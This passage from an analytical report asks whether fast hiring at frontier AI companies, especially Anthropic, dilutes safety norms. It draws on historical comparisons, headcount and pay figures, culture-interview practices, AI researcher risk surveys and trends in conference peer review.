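These fields are well documented because something went wrong or frightened people, so they may make rapid growth look more dangerous than it is. Fields that grew fast without trouble attract fewer investigations. After 1974, for example, France's state utility built more than 50 reactors in about 20 years, using a few standard designs, without an accident as serious as Three Mile Island. Having one well-organised employer may have helped prevent such an accident, as it seems to have done in the US Navy.

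Almost nobody measured safety norms before problems emerged. Kemeny's commission could describe attitudes in 1979 but had no comparable survey from 1965, and inspectors looked closely at Texas A&M only after a scandal. An equally thorough search might have found similar failures in the same field ten years earlier, or in a field that was not growing.

Three cases are also too few to show how much each cause contributed when several operated at once, as in American nuclear power, which had inexperienced utilities, poor training and overworked regulators in the same years. None of the cases shows how high pay affects recruitment, since the new wealth in genetic engineering went mainly to founders and investors. The cases may also understate the effect of dilution in a field whose workforce doubles in a year, because none of these workforces is known to have grown that fast.

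| | Nuclear power | Genetic engineering | Biodefence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of growth | Operating reactors up 17% a year, 1970–78 | A few laboratories to a standard method in under ten years | Registered level 3 laboratories up 35% a year and approved staff up 6%, 2004–08 |
| Who came and why | Utilities that wanted cheap power | Biologists who wanted discoveries, then companies that wanted products | Universities and public agencies with new federal money |
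| Norms beforehand | Large safety margins, little attention to operation | A voluntary pause that colleagues respected | Written precautions, but weak reporting at Fort Detrick |
| What changed | Too few experts for the number of plants | One laboratory was slow to disclose a breach; later evidence justified looser rules | Almost three times as many laboratories per inspector |
| Who repaired it | INPO and the NRC | The NIH, which revised the rules as evidence came in | Nobody fully; oversight was still fragmented in 2014 |
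| View it best supports | Formalisation, after a long lag, with some dilution before it | Competition and leadership, for the breach only | Leadership |

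## How fast AI companies have hired, what they pay and whom they select

As far as the records show, none of those three workforces ever doubled in a year. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has more than doubled its staff annually for most of its existence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta are frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models, and they compete for the same few thousand researchers and engineers. Anthropic's growth is the easiest to follow because the company had to disclose its staff numbers and costs before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

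### Headcounts

*Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, taking both figures from the share-sale filing. For 2023, the best source is Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, which reports that Anthropic grew from 85 people to 300 in less than a year. According to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* (2026), Anthropic's own researchers say the company tripled in size in the year to October 2026. That implies it had about 1,800 employees in autumn 2025.

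These headcounts also show that even if nobody had left, only 940 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees could have joined before 2025.

| Date | Anthropic employees | Largest possible share of September 2026 staff who had joined by then |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 | 2% |
| Late 2023 | 300 | 6% |
| End of 2024 | 940 | 18% |
| Autumn 2025 | about 1,800 | 33% |
| 30 September 2026 | 5,300 | 100% |

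Other companies also hired fast, though their figures are less complete. Pasricha reports that OpenAI went from 375 employees in February 2023 to 770 later that year, and that Cohere, a smaller developer, went from 150 to 275. In 2026 OpenAI planned to roughly double its headcount, according to ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*, but this minor website for sales teams is a weak source. Google and Meta report staff numbers for the whole company, and most of those employees are not involved in training AI models.

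Many of Anthropic's recruits don't train models either. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company was advertising more than 600 jobs in November 2026. About 120 were in sales, just over 60 in AI research and engineering, and 50 in security. A salesperson who cares little about safety may still push for an early launch, but is not in a position to skip a safety test.

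### How long the typical employee has been there

The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median Anthropic employee has been there for roughly nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) stresses that this is his own analysis, based on the company's youth and rapid growth, and not something Anthropic has disclosed. By the earlier formula for median tenure, nine months implies an entry rate of

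ln 2 / 0.75 = 0.92 a year.

The headcounts suggest that he is about right, and if anything slightly high. Growth from 940 to 5,300 in 21 months is a continuous rate of

ln(5,300 / 940) / 1.75 = 0.99 a year.

The entry rate must be at least that high, because the company also has to replace people who leave. The median would be 8.4 months if nobody left and 7.6 months if 10% of staff left each year.

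The formula assumes steady growth, which Anthropic may not have had. Ontargetish gives a headcount of about 5,000 in June 2026, though that may be a rounded figure. If it is correct, hiring slowed sharply over the summer, fewer people were brand new in September, and the median was close to Kedrosky's nine months.

Because Anthropic tripled its staff in a year, it had at most one employee with a year's service for every two without. That is at most 0.5 veterans per newcomer, compared with 0.8 in the field that doubles yearly. In the small model of commitment, with an entry rate of 1.09 (growth of 0.99 plus departures of 0.1), 61% of members would keep a norm if 30% of newcomers arrived with it, and 80% would if 70% did. The model's numbers are invented, but they suggest that whom the company selects matters a great deal at this pace of hiring.

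### New to the company or new to the work

An engineer who joins Anthropic from Google DeepMind is new to the company but not to the field. Nobody has published how many of Anthropic's recruits had worked on frontier models before, but their seniority gives a clue. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the company's employment records by its own researchers. The share of technical recruits in junior posts fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, and the junior share of all technical staff fell from 21% to 14%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), which quotes the study.

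This weakens the case for dilution, since more than nine in ten technical recruits now arrive with some professional habits. But if Anthropic's technical departments grew as fast as the rest of the company, the number of junior technical staff more than tripled even as their share fell. Seniority is also a poor measure of experience with this hazard. Someone who spent ten years on ordinary business software learned to test it carefully, but may also have learned that a fault can always be patched after release. The navy veterans at Three Mile Island also brought habits from their earlier work that did not suit the plant.

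Anthropic hires fewer juniors partly because its AI agents now do much of the work juniors used to do. According to Wallstreetcn, about a third of its machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software managers said in an internal survey in April 2026 that they had hired fewer people because of AI. By August, employees' agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

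Veterans also need attention to teach newcomers. An experienced engineer who spends the day watching agents has less time to notice that a new colleague skipped a check, and the new colleague may be watching agents too. The study did not look at this, and agents might also catch some skipped checks. It found that hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgement than on technical expertise. Judgement should help with safety. Autonomy could help or hurt, because people who need little supervision may also be less likely to ask for it.

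### What the companies pay

The largest offers came from Meta, which set out to recruit leading researchers from its rivals in 2025. That June, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and press reports soon described packages worth hundreds of millions. In September 2026, a researcher whose package was reportedly worth more than $1 billion left Meta after a year, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026). Only a handful of people receive such offers. The totals usually include shares that vest over several years, so this researcher probably collected only part of the package.

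Anthropic's accounts give a better idea of what a whole workforce costs. The company spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, which Kabir works out at $106,920 per person per month, or almost $1.3 million a year. This figure covers more than salary. It includes shares, which a company has to record as an expense at their estimated value although it pays no cash for them.

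Anthropic's personnel costs rose by 486% from a year earlier to $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, which implies they were about $540 million in the first half of 2025. EconoTimes reports that shares accounted for $1.9 billion of the increase and cash for $510 million. Even if all the costs in the first half of 2025 were cash, cash made up only about a third of the total a year later. If its share was no higher in the third quarter, the average employee received at most about $430,000 a year in cash.

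That is still very high pay, and senior engineers can earn much more. Fore reports that Anthropic was advertising base salaries of $350,000 to $850,000 for "staff" software engineers, a senior grade. Anthropic told investors that competition for qualified employees was "exceptionally intense" and had increased significantly.

The shares are now worth far more than the salaries. Before the sale, employees held about 1.8 billion options, which are rights to buy a share at a fixed price, and more than 1.1 billion other share awards, according to Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*. The options had an average price of $2.91, so at the sale price of $83 the average option was worth about $80. All the holdings together were worth roughly $235 billion, an average of $44 million for each of the 5,300 employees.

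Few employees hold a stake close to the average. Cameron cites estimates by Hill.com that up to 2,800 people hold more than $10 million each and about 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If most of these people still work at Anthropic, the typical stake is around $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. Kedrosky points out that recent hires received their shares at much higher prices than early employees did, so they have gained less from the boom.

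Under the same assumptions as the earlier illustration, an engineer with $40 million in shares would lose $2.3 million on average by objecting to a launch. The early employees with the most shares are also the ones newcomers would look to as examples, though those who already own their shares outright can best afford to resign.

### How Anthropic chose its early staff

Anthropic began with a group unusually committed to AI safety. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Most early employees came from the AI safety community, a loose network of researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing AI disasters. Many also belonged to the effective altruism movement, which uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and has come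 to rank AI among the most neglected risks.

*Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) recounts from memory how an early recruit was hired in 2022. A co-founder took him aside after lunch for a long talk about how to make AI go well. A recruiter then asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, adding that all the co-founders had done so. The company probably learned more from each of these conversations than it would have from a standard interview question. It is hard to fake an hour's interest in AI policy with someone who thinks about little else, and a person who mainly wants to be rich will hesitate to give away two-thirds of their equity.

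Neither method works as well at Anthropic's present size. Seven founders cannot hold long talks with thousands of recruits and many more candidates. The supply of committed people is also limited. Anthropic added almost 4,400 employees between the end of 2024 and September 2026, four times the estimated number of people working full time on AI safety worldwide in 2025. So most of its new staff must have come from outside that field, however carefully it chose them.

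*Anthropic candidates face blunt money question in job interviews* (Mills, 2026) cites an unnamed source who says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. This second-hand account is evidence that Amodei is worried, but not that the recruits have changed. His reported worry is the selection view's central concern, and it comes from inside a company with much to lose by admitting it.

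### The question about the stock going to zero

Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview with an employee nominated by colleagues. One applicant told Mills they were asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Other applicants remembered a milder question about safety decisions that might reduce revenue. A former employee said interviewers get suggested questions but not a full script. Interviewers also ask candidates to describe a moral dilemma they have faced and what they did about it.

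Accounts differ on when Anthropic began asking candidates the money question. Two former employees told Mills that it had not been part of the process before, while posts on Blind, an anonymous site for workers, suggest that candidates were being asked it in 2025. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has said that the company has had a culture interview "since day one". They may all be right if the company added the question to the interview later. That would be consistent with Anthropic no longer taking its recruits' motives for granted.

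The question describes an extreme case, but it has some basis in how Anthropic is set up. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A recruit would therefore be wrong to assume that the job always puts profit first.

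The question is a weak test of caution, though, because the right answer is obvious and anyone can give it. Even a sincere answer about money is little evidence of whether someone will rerun a doubtful test. One candidate wrote on Blind that they had honestly said they would not be happy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". If that impression was correct, the interview may sometimes penalize honesty, which a company needs in people who have to report their own mistakes. The question about a moral quandary is probably better, since it is about what candidates did rather than how they would feel.

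Coaching may weaken the screening further. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for private coaching or mock interviews with engineers from leading AI companies. Aline Lerner, founder of the interview-preparation company Interviewing.io, told Bloomberg that this made sense if "now your salary goes up by $200,000". Much of the coaching may be for the technical interviews, but the question about money has appeared in the press, so anyone can rehearse an answer to it for free.

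A hypothetical example shows how rehearsal could make a culture interview less useful. Suppose 40% of applicants are committed to the mission, and 90% of them pass the interview, as do 40% of the others. Committed people then make up 60% of those who pass. If rehearsal doubles the others' pass rate to 80%, that share drops to 43%, barely above the 40% among all applicants. A company can't tell from a higher overall pass rate alone whether this has happened, because the rate would also rise if more applicants were committed.

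Anthropic also does not negotiate its offers, according to Mills, which should deter some people who mainly want the highest offer. Its reputation may also attract the people it wants. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that many recruits had joined because of some "responsible or positive practice" and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. In *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why* (Fore, 2026), he describes this as a way to make rivals copy the practice. If it works, careful recruits can raise standards even at companies they never join. The only evidence for this so far is Amodei's own account.

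### What other companies ask

Much less is public about how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta judge a candidate's attitude to safety. Journalists have reported these companies' job offers in detail but written very little about their interviews. The companies may ask a question similar to Anthropic's without attracting attention. Anthropic's question became news because the company presents itself as unusually careful and was about to make its staff rich.

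Meta's offers still influenced which people it hired. A researcher who turns down $100 million to stay where they are values something else more, but that may be loyalty, independence or doubt about Meta's prospects rather than caution. The people who accepted may have wanted the money, more computing power or a fresh start. As in the Ugandan experiment, the size of an offer may also affect what candidates think the job is about. None of this is evidence of how carefully the recruits work.

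### Growth in safety staff

Newcomers would at least have experts to consult if companies were adding safety specialists as fast as other staff. The usual estimate is that the AI safety workforce grew from about 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, with two half-time workers counted as one. Longterm Wiki's *Field Building Analysis* repeats this estimate and credits Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

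| | 2022 | 2025 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety workers | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| Non-technical safety workers, such as policy staff | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 | 40% |

The growth rates in the table come from the headcounts and differ from the wiki's rates, which are 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for non-technical staff. At the wiki's rates, the total would have reached only about 750 by 2025. Those rates may cover a longer period, or the 2022 count may have missed people whom the later count included. The totals may also be too low, according to the wiki, because many people work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves as safety organisations.

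Even the faster rate is far below Anthropic's. At the start of 2023 the world had almost five safety workers for every Anthropic employee, and by autumn 2025 it had about 0.6. The comparison is crude because Anthropic is one company that started from almost nothing. A better one would divide each frontier company's safety staff by its total staff every year, but the companies do not publish those numbers. Still, the number of technical safety workers took three years to double, while OpenAI doubled its whole staff within 2023.

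Training programmes are adding recruits to AI safety, but slowly. MATS, a three-to-four-month research programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, accepted between 3% and 5% of its 1,220 applicants for summer 2024, or about 35 to 60 people. Its former participants include researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. BlueDot Impact, which runs an eight-week online course, has trained more than 6,000 people since 2022. Of 342 people who took the course in 2022, 37% now work full time on AI safety, but BlueDot estimates that only 20 of them would not be doing so without the course.

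The safety workforce is also short of experienced people. If it grew by 40% a year and 10% of its members left each year, the median safety worker in 2025 had been in the field for about 19 months. The companies can outbid almost every other employer for experienced safety workers. Longterm Wiki reports that frontier companies pay two to five times academic salaries and that government AI safety institutes struggle to compete with them, much as financial regulators struggled to compete with banks.

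The number of safety workers is a poor measure of a company's safety norms, because the engineers who train and release the models have to follow those norms too. A company could double its safety team while everyone else became less careful, or it could rely on a small team because its engineers already checked one another's work.

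## Have AI researchers' views on risk and oversight changed?

Surveys can measure views on risk across the field, not only among safety specialists. The longest series began in 2016, well before the hiring boom, and covers attitudes, such as how likely researchers think a disaster is and whether they think society should put more effort into preventing one. No long-running survey appears to have covered how often AI researchers skip tests or report their own mistakes, which would be a closer measure of safety norms.

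### Concern before the boom

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from the early 2010s, in which experts put the chance that superintelligent machines would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at 31%. Many of them had attended conferences on the theory of AI or on building human-level machines, so they had probably thought about the question more than most programmers had.

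A better baseline for mainstream machine learning is a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at the field's two main conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. Of these researchers, 48% wanted society to prioritize safety research more. Respondents also read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Only 39% thought the argument pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field.

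Mainstream researchers' concern about risk could therefore have fallen somewhat, but not far. Concern started much higher at Anthropic, which drew early recruits from the AI safety community. At such a company, concern could have fallen even while it rose across the field.

### The AI Impacts surveys from 2016 to 2023

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, repeated the 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023. Almost all the questions stayed the same, according to the group's *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) compares the results.

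| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People invited | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Half the authors at the same two conferences | Authors at six conferences and journals |
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Want society to give safety research a higher priority | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
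| Year by which machines have an even chance of outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

Support for safety research rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and 2022, then barely changed. The rise came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the hiring that followed. The 2023 survey cannot show how that hiring affected attitudes, because AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022, nearly all of whom had joined the field before the hiring began.

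Grace and colleagues checked two changes that might have distorted the comparison. In 2023 they gave some respondents a new definition of safety research that included work on biased AI systems, but these people answered much like the others. Respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML also held views similar to those of the full sample, so adding four venues probably made little difference.

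A subtler problem is that respondents rate priority "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Someone whose views stay the same may answer "more" one year and "about the same" a few years later, once society has started to do more. The number of people working on AI safety was growing in these years, so a steady 70% could conceal a rise in the amount of safety research that respondents want.

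The answers about disaster are harder to interpret. When AI Impacts asked people to divide 100% among five possible outcomes of advanced AI, from extremely good to extremely bad, the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of people who gave it at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. But the averages hardly changed for two questions directly about human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. One rose from 15.7% to 16.2% and the other fell from 20.5% to 19.4%.

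Only 149 people answered the first of these direct questions in 2022, so its average could easily be off by three or four points, but an error that size would not hide a five-point fall. Researchers' fear of extinction therefore probably did not decline much between 2022 and 2023, and quoting only the first question exaggerates the change. Their fear did not rise much either, even though they brought forward their forecast of when machines will outperform people at everything by 13 years.

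Researchers can also want more safety research without seeing a reason to work more slowly or delay a launch. In the same 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% preferred faster progress. More than half thought people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Although 54% now considered Russell's problem very important or among the most important in the field, respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI.

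### Regulation and safeguards

AI Impacts also ran a survey in 2024. In a July 2025 reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025), Grace wrote that the results "should be out soon", but they don't seem to have appeared. More recent evidence therefore comes from separate studies that asked different people different questions.

*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems that might be able to feel or perceive. The median researcher gave a 1% chance that such a system already existed and a 70% chance that one would exist by 2100. Each person then saw seven statements, chosen at random from 14, about what developers and governments should do.

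| Statement | AI researchers | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Developers should start putting safeguards in place now | 68% agree | 85% agree |
| Developers should never choose to build such systems | 17% agree, 59% disagree | 41% agree, 31% disagree |
| Governments should regulate such systems immediately | 41% agree, 40% disagree | 66% agree |
| Governments should never regulate such systems | 78% disagree | 70% disagree |

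Researchers were far more willing to ask developers than governments to act now. But few opposed regulation on principle, and they rejected never regulating even more often than the public did. They disagreed mainly about timing. The results are weak evidence of views on other AI risks, because the statement about safeguards did not specify what the safeguards were for. Many people who want rules for dangerous systems may also see no need for rules about conscious ones.

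Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The researchers included seven people at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine at universities. The interviewers asked whether AI would take over AI research, what the risks were and how people should respond to them.

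Researchers at frontier companies and universities disagreed most about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems design better AI systems ever faster until they no longer need people. The academics were more sceptical. But 20 of the 25 researchers ranked the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, so at least four of the nine academics must have done so.

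So the company researchers were not playing down the danger. Many expected more dramatic change than the academics did and were helping to bring it about. An outsider might call this reckless, and the researchers might reply that the technology is coming anyway and that careful people should build it. The interviews cannot settle that argument, but they show that people can believe strongly in the risk and still work at the companies that create it.

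Almost all the interviewees favoured making companies more transparent. They were split on "red lines", limits that should trigger a major response from developers or governments if an AI system crosses them. One startup founder predicted that companies would be reluctant to hold a model back because they are under pressure to show investors rising revenue. This is close to the view that competition erodes caution, but the founder was not describing something a company had already done.

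These 25 people were not typical of AI researchers. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, many of whom had written about self-improving AI or had been personally recommended. Those with no interest in the subject had little reason to accept.

### Forecasts of harm and of progress

Recent surveys of experts include alarming estimates of AI risk, but these do not necessarily mean that AI researchers have become more worried. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to estimate the harm from 24 kinds of AI risk (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts gave 18 of these risks more than a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. They put the chance of a catastrophe from competition between developers or countries at 16.6%.

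That looks much worse than the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys, but a catastrophe here could be a $100 billion financial loss, which is far less severe than human extinction. Many of the experts were people who study AI policy or manage AI risks rather than AI researchers. The experts held the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it most responsible for dealing with the risks.

Anthropic's survey of its staff better shows what people inside a frontier company expect. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked the company's staff and the American public mostly the same questions in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary, gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 US adults. Of the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, as did 39% of the public. More than half the employees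 thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The survey's main findings concern capabilities, productivity and jobs, so they do not show whether the staff were cautious. Among both employees and the public, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The employees seem to have differed from the public mainly in how much progress they expected, not in how they reasoned about its effects. Changes in safety concern in other surveys could likewise reflect changed expectations about progress. A researcher who starts to expect very powerful AI in three years instead of thirty may become more worried without becoming more cautious by temperament.

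Another reason comparisons with the public are a poor test of erosion is that people who choose to build a technology have probably always been more optimistic about it than everyone else. Eileen Yam, who directs science research at the Pew Research Center, told Robert Wiblin about a wide gap between a wary public and optimistic AI insiders. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026) finds wide gaps over employment, the economy and healthcare. To detect a decline in caution, one would have to compare today's researchers with earlier ones.

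### How an average can hide what happened

Even a perfect series of surveys could mislead if it reported only averages. Suppose a field has 1,000 members, of whom 60% want stricter safety measures. Over the next few years, support among these veterans rises to 80%, while 3,000 newcomers arrive, of whom 50% want stricter measures. The field now has 800 supportive veterans and 1,500 supportive newcomers, so the average is

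2,300 / 4,000 = 57.5%.

Average support has fallen by 2.5 points even though the veterans as a group have become much more concerned. The veterans make up a quarter of the field and their support rose by 20 points, which adds 5 points to the average. Newcomers make up the other three-quarters and their support is 10 points below where the veterans' started, which subtracts 7.5 points.

The average can also rise while support among veterans falls. If veterans' support fell from 60% to 50% while newcomers arrived at 75%, the average would rise to 69%, and journalists would report growing concern. The rise in the AI Impacts surveys between 2016 and 2022 therefore does not prove that anyone changed their mind.

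The rise in support for more safety research, from 48% in 2016 to 70% in 2023, suggests that newcomers were not dragging support down. Half of the 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for five years or less. If only 48% of them had wanted more safety research, 92% of the longer-serving half would have had to want it to produce an average of 70%. More likely, people who joined after 2016 arrived more concerned than the researchers already in the field, or soon became so. That counts against the dilution view for this period, at least for attitudes.

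Departures can also change the average. If 200 of the 600 supporters in the original field resigned, support would fall from 60% to 50% without anyone changing their mind or joining. Surveys of published authors are especially prone to this problem, because a researcher who moves to a company that publishes little may drop out of the sample while still building AI. Petitions and resignations can't replace surveys, because the people involved are self-selected. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that serving Anthropic staff publicly endorsed a departing colleague's warning in September 2026, but this doesn't show what their other colleagues thought.

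### Newcomers, veterans and employers

The obvious remedy is to compare newcomers with veterans directly. Grace and colleagues came close to doing so in 2023. They looked up public information about a random sample of 369 respondents, including when each had started a doctorate, how often others had cited their work and whether they worked in industry or at a university. They checked whether people who differed in these ways also held different beliefs about when machines would outperform people and how that would turn out. Most of these characteristics made little difference, but they report that women expected less extreme outcomes and that people who had studied in Asia expected such machines sooner.

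This is the closest thing to a test of whether recent entrants worry less, and it does not support the selection view. But a sample of 369 could miss a modest difference, and the respondents had all published before the boom. The check also concerned forecasts, and people who agree about the chance of disaster may still disagree about whether to delay a release.

Where researchers worked made little difference either. Those in industry and those at universities both gave human extinction a median probability of 5%. Industry researchers gave an extremely good outcome a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% among academics. But "industry" covers far more than the frontier companies, so these results don't contradict the divide that Field and colleagues found in their interviews.

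The survey's biggest weakness is that it underrepresents the people with the most influence over how companies build AI. Grace and colleagues compared the 369 respondents with 589 people who had not replied. People in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Since the overall response rate was 15%, about 9% of those in industry and 10% of the most cited responded.

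The survey does not seem to have attracted mainly people preoccupied with disaster. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress and offered $50 for taking part. Of the respondents, 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of machines smarter than people.

People's estimates varied more with how much they had thought about the subject than with where they worked. Those who had thought about it a lot gave extinction a median probability of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it little. The preprint also reports that 71% of the first group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but this conflicts with the 5% median for that group in another of its tables.

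*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a survey of 111 AI experts. Those least familiar with ideas from AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. Only 21% of respondents had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek power or resources to achieve them. Yet 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

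If unfamiliarity with AI safety causes the lack of concern, a boom that brings in people from ordinary software could lower the average level of concern, and a short course might raise it again. The dilution view would predict this. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so concern may lead to familiarity instead, and the course might change very little.

### Age, date and year of entry

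A survey that recorded when everybody joined would still leave a problem, because three things could explain a difference in attitudes. People may change as they gain experience, which researchers call an age effect although here it means time in the field. Events such as a serious accident may change everyone at once. And people who joined in different years may have been different from the start. The three are hard to separate because they are tied together by

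survey date = year of entry + years in the field.

Suppose annual surveys find that 50% of each year's newcomers want stricter safety measures, and that support within each intake then rises by three points a year. One explanation is that the field teaches newcomers caution as they gain experience. Another is that alarming news raises everyone's support by three points a year, while each intake would, without that news, start three points lower than the one before. The two effects cancel out among newcomers, so each intake still starts at 50%. Both explanations fit every survey perfectly. If the second is correct, the field is attracting people who are less careful each year, and this will become obvious only when the alarming news stops.

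Comparing people after equal time in the field does not solve this problem. Someone who joined in 2022 reaches two years' experience in 2024, while someone who joined in 2025 reaches it in 2027, and events in between may affect their answers. Surveying both on the same day removes that difference but leaves them with unequal experience.

Surveying the same people repeatedly rules out newcomers as the cause of any change in the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute does this with a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. In April and May 2026, it revisited a question from 2025 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked the panel to forecast harm under specified scenarios for AI progress, which helps to distinguish people who expect faster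 progress from people who consider a given amount of progress more dangerous. But a fixed panel cannot show what newcomers think, and this one is not a sample of people who build AI.

A sudden break is easier to detect than a gradual trend. Suppose all intakes up to 2022 follow much the same path, and those from 2023 onwards start ten points lower and stay that far below in every later survey. Experience builds up gradually and news reaches everyone, so neither would easily explain a gap between two neighbouring intakes. A change in who joined, or in how companies trained them, would be a better explanation.

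Anthropic is well placed to look for such a break because its workforce tripled in a year, it knows when each employee started, and about a quarter of its staff have already answered a survey. It could ask people whether they had recently raised a concern, reported their own mistake or seen a colleague skip a check, and compare the answers by starting date and team. If it repeated the questions every six months and tracked who left, it could tell whether any gap was closing because newcomers were improving or veterans were getting worse.

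## Have the AI research community's review and release practices held up?

Surveys record what AI researchers believe about risk, but not whether they do the careful work their colleagues expect of them. Peer review offers some evidence of that, because it is an informal duty and people measured its quality both before and during the boom. The large conferences depend on unpaid researchers to read one another's papers closely and judge them fairly. Review quality is not a safety norm, since a careless review rarely injures anyone. Caution about releasing AI models is much closer to one, but the data on it are worse.

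### More papers and newer reviewers

NeurIPS submissions rose 27% a year, from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML submissions rose 56% a year, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. ICLR, a third major conference in the field, received about 490 submissions in 2017 and 19,525 in 2026. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a report in Nature that the 2027 total looks set to exceed 60,000. The number of researchers has probably grown more slowly than the number of submissions, because AI tools now help each author produce more papers.

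Complaints about the effect of growth on standards began well before these numbers. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) described four bad habits in the field's papers: presenting speculation as explanation, failing to identify which change to a system had improved it, using mathematics to impress, and misusing technical terms. Lipton and Steinhardt suspected that rapid expansion was partly to blame, because it gave each reviewer more papers and reduced the share of reviewers who were experienced. Inexperienced reviewers might be fooled by a spurious theorem, and overworked experienced ones might fall back on a mental checklist.

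"Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship" (2018) welcomes the field's rapid growth but speculates that it contributed to weaker scholarship. The paper also blames complacency after rapid progress, and attention from journalists and investors. That last explanation is closer to the view that competition erodes norms. The paper's examples can't show whether newcomers were worse, because Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt chose them from their own work and that of established researchers to protect junior ones. They also cite a 1976 complaint that AI researchers had abandoned self-discipline, so the boom cannot have created the whole problem.

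Conference records provide partial evidence of whether review practices have held up. At NeurIPS, the number of reviewers kept pace with submissions between 2014 and 2025. The conference had 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 submissions in 2014, or 1.14 submissions per reviewer, and 20,518 for 21,575 in 2025, or 1.05. At ICLR, however, submissions rose by 68% in 2026 while the number of reviewers fell slightly.

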